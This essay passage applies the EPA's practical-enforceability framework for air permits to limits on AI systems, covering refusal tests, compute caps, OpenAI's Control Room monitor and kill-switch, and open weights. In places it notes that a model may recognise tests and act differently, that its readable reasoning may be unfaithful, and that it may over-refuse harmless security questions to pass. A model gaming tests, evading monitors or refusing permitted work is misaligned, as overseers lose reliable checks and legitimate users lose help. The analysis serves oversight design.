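### The three parts of practical enforceability

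Since 1989, EPA guidance has called for limits that an inspector can check. In its 2021 audit of permits for synthetic minor sources, the EPA Office of Inspector General drew three requirements from that guidance. A permit should contain a technically accurate limit, a time period for the limit, and a method for determining whether the plant complies.

A limit is technically accurate if it rests on the most representative data available and names the equipment it covers. The cap of 4,750 generator-hours in the earlier example holds forty diesel generators to 95 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but only if each engine emits no more than 40 pounds an hour. At 43 pounds, the same hours produce about 102 tons, and the data center emits as much as a major source even though it obeyed the cap. The permit file should therefore include evidence for the 40-pound figure, such as a manufacturer's guarantee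 or a test of the engines.

The period should be short, and never longer than the rolling 12 months used for the generators. The longer the period, the longer an inspector must wait for the total and the longer a fault can go unnoticed.

The method is the measurement, record or calculation used to decide whether the plant has complied. Suppose a plant must emit less than 100 tons a year. The owner's usual formula gives 104 tons, but a different, defensible formula gives 97. If the permit doesn't name a formula, the owner can switch to the second and report that the plant stayed below the limit.

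### What the measuring tools can miss

Permit writers have five main tools for checking a limit, and each has its own blind spots.

| Tool | What it provides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous emissions monitor | The amount of a pollutant in the exhaust, all year | Other pollutants, leaks elsewhere on the site, and any time the monitor is out of order |
| Stack test | The emission rate during a test lasting hours | Whatever happens between tests |
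| Readings of temperature, pressure or oxygen | Signs that control equipment is working normally | Changes in emissions that don't affect the reading |
| Fuel and hour records | How much the plant ran | Dirtier engines, failed controls and false entries |
| Emission factor | A typical emission rate for that kind of equipment | Differences between this plant and a typical one |

A continuous monitor is the most direct check, but it needs shelter, electricity and equipment to record the data. EPA's air office told the auditors that many gas production sites have no electricity and run their equipment on the pressure of the gas. At sites like these and at many small plants, the permit writer has to combine the cheaper tools.

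For the forty generators, a stack test could measure how many pounds of pollution an engine emits per hour, and the hour meters would show how long each one ran. Multiplying the two gives the year's emissions. If the engines had catalysts to clean their exhaust, temperature readings would help show that the catalysts kept working after the test. Leaving out any of these measurements can make the calculation unreliable.

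Emission factors are the easiest method to use but often the weakest, because they are based on data from other equipment. They caused some of the problems with the wood pellet plants.

A check on a known date gives people a chance to behave better that day. The economist Eric Zou studied this in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), using the public monitors that determine whether an area's air meets federal standards. Some of these ran only one day in six, on a schedule known in advance. Zou found from satellite data that the air over monitored areas was worse on days when the monitors were off. Local governments also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some officials helped to reduce pollution on those days.

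Satellite data on a whole area can't show that any particular plant cheated. But a plant owner who knows the date of a stack test has an opportunity to cheat, and can also service the equipment the day before. Surprise visits and continuous readings make this harder.

### What auditors found in 30 permits

The 2021 audit covered 16 natural gas facilities, eight in Colorado and eight in Oklahoma. The EPA Office of Inspector General chose the two states because they had many synthetic minor sources in that industry, then picked facilities at random from those permitted to emit at least 80 percent of the major-source threshold. The facilities' 30 permits contained 523 limits, 352 on emissions and 171 on production or operation.

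Twenty-three of the 30 permits fell short of EPA's guidance in some way.

| Fault | Limits affected, out of 523 |
|---|---|
| Too little evidence to verify the limit | 96 |
| Time period didn't follow the guidance | 25 |
| No stated method of checking | 26 |
| Too little monitoring of control equipment | 55 |

More than 300 limits had none of these faults, even assuming that no limit had more than one. Most permits still failed because they averaged about 17 limits each, and one faulty limit can matter a great deal if it is the one keeping a plant below the threshold.

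The auditors couldn't tell whether the 96 limits without enough evidence were correct. In 41 cases the permit file didn't explain where an emission factor came from. One permit cited only "conservative" factors from the Texas environmental agency, without saying which ones or where to find them. Another 35 limits depended on assumptions about how well control equipment worked. For 20 of those, the permit writer assumed that the equipment removed 95 percent or more of the pollution, with no test or manufacturer's guarantee on file.

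The faulty time periods looked more like clerical errors. Nine came from one Colorado permit whose writer had left out the rolling totals, and 14 came from Oklahoma permits based on a template that gave annual limits only as tons per year. All 26 limits with no method of checking were in Oklahoma. Most capped VOC emissions from engines, under a permit that did not require VOC tests on the engines.

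The 55 limits with too little monitoring were probably the most serious problem. Many gas sites burn off waste vapors in an enclosed combustion device, a kind of contained flare. One facility in the audit would have emitted 1,127 tons of VOCs a year without its device, and its permit assumed that the device destroyed 95 percent of them. The facility's status depended on that percentage:

| Share of VOCs destroyed | Tons emitted in a year |
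|---|---|
| 95 percent | 56 |
| 91 percent | 101 |
| 60 percent | 451 |
| None, because the pilot light is out | 1,127 |

Most of the permits required operators to check that the pilot light was burning and to look for smoke. These checks are useful because a device with no pilot light destroys nothing and smoke is a sign of poor combustion, but they can't show whether a device destroys 95 percent of the vapors or some lower share. In a 2014 study, EPA researchers found that a device at one of eight sites destroyed only 60 percent. The temperature inside the combustion chamber would be a better guide, though measuring it at a remote site can be expensive and sometimes dangerous.

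Another facility's permitted emissions were about 95 tons a year. If one of its four combustion devices had dropped to 60 percent efficiency for only six days, the total would have passed 100 tons, and the facility's monitoring might never have detected this.

Both states had carried out the inspections that EPA expected of them. Every facility had received at least one full evaluation between fiscal years 2015 and 2020, and the inspectors' reports contained all the required information. The weakness was in how officials had written the permits. If a permit requires only that the pilot light be burning, a plant passes inspection once the inspector confirms that it is.

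EPA was unlikely to catch this because neither its headquarters nor its regional offices routinely reviewed synthetic minor permits. Staff at the regional office responsible for Colorado said that overseeing minor sources wasn't part of their job.

EPA's air office accepted that good monitoring matters but denied that state officials lacked the technical information to require it. It cited federal rules on combustion devices, which call for an initial test and monthly checks for smoke. The auditors replied that these checks did not prove a device was achieving 95 percent all the time. They agreed that the lack of electricity was a real obstacle, and settled for asking EPA to reconsider the monitoring rules at their next review.

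An audit of 16 facilities in one industry can't show how common these faults are among the country's more than 27,000 synthetic minor sources. Remote gas sites are harder to monitor than most factories, but missing evidence and vague methods aren't caused by remoteness and could appear in a permit for any kind of plant.

### Who pays for the test

Colorado officials told the auditors that combustion devices met the 95 percent figure most of the time in field tests. The companies had conducted those tests themselves and had an interest in passing, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

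*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested how much this matters. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the customer.

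For two years the researchers put a randomly chosen group of plants under different rules. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check that the auditor had reported them accurately. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new rules were far less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

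The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors and how much from repeating measurements. American regulators also have different powers from Gujarat's. Still, auditors reported much more honestly once the plants stopped choosing and paying them, and the plants responded by polluting less. An agency that relies on company-funded tests could copy the cheapest part of the reform by repeating a few tests without warning.

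### Plants that nobody visited

A well-written limit also needs someone to check it. EPA asks state and local agencies to list their high-emitting synthetic minor sources, those with limits at 80 percent or more of the major-source threshold, and to inspect each one at least every five years. The data center with the 95-ton cap would belong on such a list. *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight Agencies* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2024) examines the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality and the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers the Los Angeles area. Both large agencies had reported no such plants.

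Texas couldn't provide a list, so the auditors went through 167 of its roughly 66,000 minor-source files and found 18 plants that seemed to qualify. The state hadn't visited 11 of the 18 from 2017 through 2022. The auditors didn't draw a statistical sample, so their findings can't be used to estimate figures for the whole state, but EPA's regional office had put the number of such plants in Texas at 200 in 2006. South Coast provided a list of 109 plants and hadn't inspected 27 of them from 2016 through 2021, including two that had gone without an inspection since 2008.

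These figures cover only missed inspections. The auditors didn't measure emissions or assess the quality of the inspections that took place, and a plant that nobody visited may still have kept to its limits.

Both agencies denied neglecting a duty. Texas said that no law or regulation required it to identify these plants, and had earlier told EPA that its own system was more comprehensive. South Coast said that the plants on its list were "conditionally exempt" and that it knew of no specific instruction from EPA to classify them as high-emitting synthetic minors. EPA's regional office for California added that 41 of the 109 had closed, including nine of the 27 without a recent inspection. But South Coast had recorded inspections at five of those nine plants years after they had supposedly closed, so at least one set of records was wrong.

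EPA sided with the agencies on the main point. Its inspection schedule is guidance that it can't force states to follow, and it said Texas and South Coast had used their discretion to check minor sources in other ways. It also objected to the auditors' suggestion that the missing inspections had increased the public's exposure to pollution. EPA was right that the auditors hadn't shown this, but it had elsewhere called periodic inspections essential to making industry comply, which is hard to reconcile with its objection.

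The Texas case also shows how an expectation can lapse. EPA recommended in 2013 that the state start identifying these plants, and Texas declined. When EPA next reviewed the program, in 2017, it didn't mention the matter. A manager at the Texas agency told the auditors that the state took this to mean its practice was acceptable.

The EPA Office of Inspector General made nine recommendations in an audit published in July 2024. EPA agreed with most of them in principle, but its plans repeatedly used phrases like "as needed" and "as appropriate". The published audit listed all nine recommendations as unresolved.

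### The promised guidance

After the 2021 audit, EPA agreed to update its guidance on practical enforceability by October 2023. It also promised to write down expectations that its staff held but had never put into official guidance. One was that a synthetic minor permit should limit the running time of any emergency generators, for example to 500 hours a year. Colorado had been leaving generators out of its permits unless they would push a plant over the major-source threshold, so inspectors had no limit to enforce.

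EPA also agreed to review a sample of permits from different industries by October 2024, and then at least every five years. By May 2024 it had completed none of the actions it promised after the audit and had postponed the first deadlines. At least three of the five recommendations remain open, including those on the permit reviews and the written expectations.

The new guidance doesn't seem to have appeared. When EPA updated its online guidance index, *Limiting Potential to Emit (PTE) & Synthetic Minor Sources*, in March 2026, the index contained no document dated later than 2018 and still included the 1989 memorandum. EPA warns that the index may be incomplete. State permit writers have EPA training slides from 2020 that cover much of the same material, but the slides aren't official guidance.

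Delays like this are common at the agency. In May 2025, EPA had 78 older recommendations that it had accepted but not yet carried out, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Compendium of Open Recommendations* (2025). EPA had taken, or expected to take, at least three years to carry out 43 of them.

### What the public can check

Members of the public can challenge a weak limit by commenting on a draft permit before the agency issues it, or by suing a plant that violates its permit. Private groups have sued data center power plants when agencies didn't act. But a lawsuit over a permit limit needs evidence, and a court may have little of it if the permit requires few records. Asking for stronger record requirements while the permit is still a draft costs less than suing later.

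Federal rules require a state to publish the owner's information and the state's own analysis of the effect on air quality, advertise them locally, and allow 30 days for comment. States haven't always done so. At the time of the 2021 audit, Oklahoma issued individual synthetic minor permits without any public comment, but the legislature had approved a rule to change this starting that September.

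In July 2026 EPA proposed to end the federal requirement to invite public comments before allowing construction of a minor source, including a synthetic minor source. Under *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026), each state could decide whether to invite comments and for how long. A state that wanted to drop its present requirements would have to hold a public hearing on the change and get EPA's approval. The proposal would not change the rules for major sources or for federally enforceable state operating permits, which some plants use to become synthetic minors.

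EPA argues mainly from the Clean Air Act, which requires states to regulate the construction of minor sources "as necessary" to meet national air quality standards. The Act requires an opportunity for public comment on major-source permits in clean-air areas but doesn't mention comment on individual minor permits. EPA infers that Congress let states decide whether to require comment for smaller plants. The present rule dates from 1973, four years before Congress created the separate program for major sources, so it wasn't written to distinguish major sources from minor ones.

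When EPA consulted state and local agencies in 2022 and 2023, many said they didn't offer a 30-day comment period for every minor project, and some were surprised to learn that EPA thought they had to. They doubted they had the staff to do it. When they invited comments on small projects, they received very few, and most of those gave them nothing to act on. Some worried that many trivial notices would make people less likely to notice an important one.

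The case against the proposal is strongest for synthetic minor sources. A small boiler that could never emit much doesn't need public review, but a synthetic minor source could emit as much as a major one if its limits failed. The 2021 audit found faults in most of the permits it examined. The EPA Office of Inspector General argued that excluding the public can lower the quality of permits, and cited EPA guidance that public participation is a central part of making a limit federally enforceable.

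Public comments can also prompt EPA to review a permit, and the proposal doesn't replace that role. Staff at EPA's regional office for Texas and Oklahoma told the auditors that they didn't routinely review synthetic minor permits, but might look at one after a press report, a citizen's complaint or a significant public comment. Without notice of a draft permit, people would have less chance to raise concerns before construction, and EPA would have less reason to review the permit.

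EPA warns states that if they approve construction without public notice, opponents may be able to challenge the approval later, when the plant applies for the operating permit that major sources need. This protects the public when a large plant adds a small unit, but usually not when a plant has accepted limits to stay below every major-source threshold, because such a plant generally doesn't need an operating permit of this kind.

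Some states already invite comments only on synthetic minor sources or on projects near places such as schools and hospitals. A federal rule based on that practice would spare agencies most trivial notices and still let the public question the most important limits. EPA asked for alternatives to its proposal. This one would address most of the states' practical complaints, but not EPA's view that the Act gives it no power to require comment at all.

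## How limits on AI systems could be checked

An air inspector can read a plant's hour meters to check whether forty generators stayed under their cap. The closest equivalent for an AI system is the log of requests and answers, which the company running the model keeps and usually only that company can read. The log gives clear evidence of whether some limits were met, but for others someone has to judge whether an answer was harmful.

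A developer can accept five main kinds of operating limit:

| Limit | Record | Who can see it | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Identity checks and account logs | The developer, and any cloud company that resells access | An active account with no valid check behind it |
| Which requests it refuses | Filter logs, stored requests and answers | The developer | Harmful answers to test requests |
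| Which tools and networks it can reach | Permission settings and network logs | The developer, and partly its cloud host | An action or connection outside the permitted list |
| How much computation it may use | Token counts and bills | The developer and cloud host, and each customer for its own use | A running total above the cap |
| Whether the developer publishes its parameters | Logs of access to the file | The developer before publication, everyone afterwards | A public copy |

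EPA expects an air permit to contain an accurate limit, a time period and a method of checking. A limit on access can meet all three. For example, a permit could require the developer to check every customer's identity before the first request and again each year. An inspector would then pick 200 accounts at random and ask for the identity documents. *Beyond Training* found that in May 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon could all trace requests to an authenticated account, but tracing a request to an account is a weaker check than the identity check a bank has to make.

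Network limits are easier to check when they are absolute. OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026. Under a rule like that, any connection is a breach, so there is no percentage to dispute. Equipment outside the machines the model runs on should log connections, so that the model can't affect the log. A customer's AI agent is harder to check because it needs to reach some websites and not others, and it can do damage with a tool it is allowed to use.

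Regulators can check a limit on computation by counting tokens, as they can check a limit on a generator's pollution by counting the hours it runs. The big providers return a token count with every answer and count a model's reasoning separately. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a cap of 10^21 operations per customer in any 30 days would allow about 5 billion tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the permit would have to state the number of operations per token, as an air permit should state the pounds of pollution per hour. The cap would slow large-scale misuse, but it wouldn't stop a model from giving an individual harmful answer.

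A ban on publishing a system's parameters is the simplest limit to state. Theft is harder to detect than publication, because a thief may keep the copy secret. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 developers' policies include commitments to protect the parameters.

### Turning a promise about cyberattacks into a limit

Refusals are the hardest of the five to check. Suppose the developer of the invoice model promises that "this model will not assist cyberattacks". Security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers, so it isn't clear what "assist" covers. "Will not" also implies a failure rate of zero, which no filter is likely to achieve. The developer would probably break the promise in the first week, and an inspector couldn't determine how serious the violation was.

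A permit could replace the promise with the terms below. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the limit | Term in the permit |
|---|---|
| Scope | Requests for help breaking into a computer system without its owner's permission, in categories the regulator defines |
| Failure | Two of three expert graders agree that an answer gives an attacker practical help beyond the free tools available on a fixed date |
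| Limit | The model fails on no more than 1 percent of test requests |
| Period and sample | Every month, 3,000 requests drawn at random from a collection the developer never sees |
| Method | The inspector sends them through ordinary customer accounts, without warning |
| Result | 20 failures or fewer is a pass, 40 or more is a breach, and anything between means a second test |
| Records | The developer keeps blocked requests, with the account and filter version, for 180 days, and a random sample of other requests for 30 days |
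| Reports | The developer reports a confirmed case of practical help to a real attacker within 72 hours |
| After a breach | A weaker model answers all questions about computer security until the system passes again |

The inspector would also repeat the test before any change to the model or filter reached customers.

The cutoffs of 20 and 40 failures allow for chance. A model that fails exactly 1 percent of the time would average 30 failures in 3,000 requests, but the number would vary from month to month. It would reach 40 or more in less than 5 percent of months, and 20 or fewer in less than 5 percent. Either result is therefore fairly strong evidence of whether the model's failure rate is above or below the 1 percent limit.

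A smaller test could give the regulator similar confidence. If the inspector sends 300 requests and finds no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 1 percent, since a model at that rate would have only a 4.9 percent chance of passing (0.99^300). But a model with a true rate of 0.5 percent, well within the limit, would pass this test only 22 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent on its first attempt at the larger test. A developer with a good filter would therefore have reason to pay for the larger sample.

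The failure rate doesn't show how much harm gets through. That also depends on how often people try:

harmful answers = harmful requests × failure rate

If a model receives 50,000 harmful requests a month and fails on 1 percent of them, it gives 500 harmful answers a month. Air permits have the same problem when they limit the emission rate but not the hours of operation, so this permit also needs a limit on attempts. It could require the developer to suspend any account with three blocked requests in 30 days until a person has reviewed it. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tries three times has about a 3 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer, compared with about 63 percent for someone who tries 100 times.

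A developer could also pass by making its model refuse every question about security. That wouldn't endanger the public directly, but it would deprive the people who defend networks of a useful tool. The regulator could publish how often each model refuses harmless security questions and let customers judge for themselves.

The test has two weaknesses that a larger sample can't fix. It covers only the kinds of request its designers thought to include, and the model may still recognize that it is being tested, though running the test from ordinary accounts at unannounced times makes that less likely.

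Even so, the terms are much easier to check than some promises companies have made. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's voluntary safety framework, under which the company will "halt further development" of a model at its highest level of risk until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security. The quoted wording doesn't define further development, and it seems to let work resume once OpenAI has specified the standards, even if it hasn't met them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach this level for hacking. An outsider would have struggled to tell from the promise alone whether OpenAI had to stop.

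### Who tests and audits now

Government institutes already test safeguards, but mostly when developers agree to it. The UK's AI Security Institute examines models before release by agreement with developers, as Ansari notes, and no statute gives it a right to do so. Both it and the US Commerce Department's testing center tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic announced both results. An inspector who needs the company's consent can't carry out the monthly test above, since a developer with a failing filter could withdraw that consent.

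The American center's independence is also in doubt. The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This might make it hard for the center to publish a bad result about a company the White House favors, or a good one about a company the White House dislikes.

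Private auditors will soon join the government testers. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that called for internal controls, outside evaluation and a board committee to review compliance. The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that President Trump described it as "morally binding".

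The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House posted a list on X. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
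| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

If a company names its auditor, anyone can check whether it hired one by the end of the year. But that deadline falls a month before the standards for the companies' controls are due, and each company will write its own standards. The accord also sets no date for finishing an audit. Unlike the air standard, it does not yet set a limit for an auditor to check.

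Audit firms have asked for more rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that a credible market would keep careless firms from undercutting those that do the work properly. Both have a commercial interest, since Desai's company sells such audits and accreditation rules can keep out new competitors. But the argument about undercutting is probably right, given what happened in Gujarat when plants chose and paid their own auditors. OpenAI has supported two California bills, AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors and SB 813 on independent safety assessments.

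### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI has published one safeguard with a number that an inspector could test. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system tracks the jobs in which its researchers run models and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in the job. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or orders a pause, depending on the risk.
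2. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions, which can take up to 35 seconds to update. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. This design is sensible because a fault stops the work instead of removing the protection. An air permit would work the same way if the generators shut down whenever their hour meters broke.

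The limit would be easy to put in a permit. An inspector could pick a job at random each month, order it stopped, and time how long that takes. But the 35 seconds start with the decision to intervene, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. A job can also produce a lot of output in 35 seconds. If it ran 1,000 copies of a model, each writing 100 tokens a second, they would produce 3.5 million tokens in that time.

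Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but the company handles its services for customers separately. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors its models in "most" internal and external uses, and in all internal uses that involve tools. A permit would need a percentage or a list of exceptions in place of "most".

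The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with California and EU law, gives an inspector only limited help with research jobs. It applies its risk process to models the company has released, and to internal models only in some cases where a model might get around oversight. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It describes full safety cases, which are complete arguments backed by evidence, as a goal to work toward.

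### Checking the amount of computation

Regulators still rely on developers' own figures for training compute. The best outside evidence available today is the cloud company's bill, which shows how many chips were rented and for how long, but not how many operations they performed. Suppose a developer rents 60,000 of the A100 chips from the earlier example for 20 weeks. At their rated speed, they could perform about 2.3 × 10^26 operations, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 40 percent of the rated speed, the total would be about 9.1 × 10^25, below the American threshold of 10^26. At 50 percent, it would be about 1.1 × 10^26, above the threshold. Regulators could therefore use the bill to detect a wildly false report, but not to settle a close case. A company that owns its chips has no such bill.

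Ansari reviews other ways to check, including software that looks at power use and network traffic. Such software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has tested it systematically on operators trying to disguise what they are doing. Electricity meters can show that a large computing job is under way, but not whether it is training a model or simulating the climate.

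The most direct method would be a tamper-resistant counter on each chip, like an hour meter on a generator. Nvidia's H100 chips already count operations, but the company designed those counters for finding faults, and the chip's control software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. A regulator who started today might have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

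### Checking what happens after training

*Beyond Training* sorts 20 ways to govern a model in use into three groups: monitoring (recording what happens), verification (showing an outsider that the record is true), and enforcement (restricting what the model does). It then rates how ready each of the 20 is.

| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Token counts, counts of reasoning and reused work, regional tracking, account tracing | Signed records of tool use, reports of capability tests, logs of sources, readable reasoning | Access control, output filters, regional limits, rate limits, agent permissions, isolation of tools, off-switches |
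| Two to three years | Logs of which parts of a model each request uses | Hardware proof of which model ran | |
| Five to ten years | | Mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer, hardware certificates for each answer | |
| Speculative | Energy use per request | | |

Fifteen of the 20 are in the top row, which means only that a major provider has the basic technology in use. A regulator may still be unable to trust it. For example, developers write the reports of their own capability tests, and a model's readable reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The ratings are one researcher's judgment. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five, and differed by one step on the other two.

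All seven forms of enforcement can be deployed now, but the strongest forms of verification are years away. Developers can therefore restrict their models but can't easily prove to an outsider that they have. These restrictions work best when the company running the model cooperates and its users have modest skills. *Beyond Training* rates none of the 20 as adequate against a capable government running the model itself.

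The gap matters for the monthly cyberattack test because an inspector may approve one version of a filter in March and have no proof that customers still get that version in April. Secure hardware could provide the proof by signing a statement of which model and software it has loaded. Nvidia supports this on its H100 and B200 chips, but none of the four providers offered it for ordinary requests to their models in May 2026. *Beyond Training* attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology, so a legal requirement might change it within a few years. Until then, sending test requests through ordinary accounts is the better check, because it tests the version that customers get.

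### Customer privacy

Unlike a generator's fuel log, records of AI use can contain confidential information about illnesses, lawsuits and unreleased products, so providers delete them quickly. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, according to *Beyond Training*, and some customers can arrange for it to store none of their content. Google's cloud service keeps records for 90 days, or 60 for certain models with both civilian and harmful uses. An inspector who arrived in June to investigate a complaint from February might find that the relevant records had already been deleted.

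The illustrative permit requires blocked requests to be kept for 180 days, six times OpenAI's default retention period. That would help an inspector but also create a store of sensitive material that hackers could steal or police could demand. Many of the blocked requests would come from people who had done nothing wrong, since filters also stop harmless questions.

A provider could instead record the time, account, filter version and token count of every request and delete the text. Those records would be enough to check limits on access and computation and to count blocked attempts, but no one could use them to judge later whether an answer was harmful. The inspector's own test requests contain no customer data, so they work even where a provider stores nothing. For a hospital that needs complete confidentiality, a regulator could combine those tests with a strict limit on who has an account.

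### When the parameters are public

All these checks depend on a company that runs the model for other people. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't check who runs the model, log users' requests, count their tokens or control which tools they connect. Users can also retrain the model, and *Beyond Training* finds that this removes its built-in safeguards. Controls outside the model remain only where someone else hosts it, such as a cloud company that checks its customers and filters their requests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require hosting companies, as well as developers and users, to secure the systems they control.

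A regulator deciding whether to let a developer publish a model therefore has little to judge except what the model could do. The regulator has to assume the maximum, as with a plant that has no enforceable limits, and this means testing the model without its safeguards before publication.

Technical fixes don't yet solve the problem. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded how ready various controls were. Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. Limits on open release got the highest grade because they face no technical obstacle. Models that users can't retrain for dangerous purposes got the lowest, which is for ideas without even a working prototype.

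Advocates of open weights reply that a model should be judged by what its publication adds to what people can already download, not by its full potential. That may be very little if a similar model is available. They also argue that open models are easier to inspect. Any researcher can test one without the developer's permission, and a checksum confirms which version it is, which a closed service can't yet prove to its customers. Users can keep private data on their own machines and can't be cut off by a company or government, as Fable's customers were in June 2026. Finally, a ban in one country may only send users to models from another.

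The argument about added risk is good for models behind the frontier, and a regulator can test it by comparing how often attackers succeed with the new model and with the best open model already available. The argument doesn't apply to the first model that reaches a dangerous ability, because nothing similar is available yet. Easy inspection is also limited, since a checksum identifies a file without showing how people use it. The point about foreign models depends on how far behind they are. If they are six months behind, keeping a dangerous model on the developer's servers for that time would still let software makers fix flaws the model can find. The developer could then publish the model once a new comparison showed that it added little risk.

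## When each approach fails

A regulator who judges a model by what it could do needs a good estimate of what people could achieve with its help. In biology, models' exam scores have given misleading estimates of this.

### When capability overstates the danger

By mid-2025, leading AI models were outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory biology. A regulator who relied on those scores would have expected the models to help amateurs a great deal. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether they did. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from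 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The measured uplift was therefore about minus 1 percentage point, but with so few successes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. Under a law with the 10-point threshold used earlier as an example, these models would have stayed in the lighter class despite their exam scores.

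The trial leaves open the possibility that the models helped. Among people with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of those without it, although that difference could be chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the other tasks before failing. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

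A threshold in percentage points can also miss a large change when success is rare. If a model raises the success rate from 1 percent to 3 percent, the uplift is only 2 points, but three times as many attackers succeed. A legislature worried about rare, catastrophic attacks would probably do better with a threshold set as a ratio, though measuring a ratio takes a much larger trial.

The result is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. The advice had become more accurate by 2026, so if bad advice partly held participants back, better models should help them more. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, because users are becoming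 more skilled and developers are connecting models to laboratory tools. However, the researchers supplied a working laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

On computer-based tasks, however, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. So a regulator could have found a large uplift or none, depending on whether the test took place on a computer or in a laboratory. Laboratory tests are closer to what a biological attack requires, but they are slow. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models before the eight-week laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February.

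### When a simple system does the harm

Capability rules can also miss harm completely, because even a simple system can hurt people if officials act on its output. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people on benefits. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

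Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no income. Averaging that income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the 13 fortnights when the person earned nothing and truthfully reported it. The scheme treated the difference as undeclared income and asked the person to disprove it. The government pursued hundreds of thousands of people for debts that many of them didn't owe. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

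The calculation is simple division, so checking a million people this way would take less than a billion operations, while the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk is 10^25 operations. No adjustment for the drift in compute thresholds would close a gap that large, and there would be nothing for a capability test to measure. Frontier laws target catastrophes and aren't meant to catch such cases. Maldonado notes that the EU's code of practice recognizes only four kinds of systemic risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

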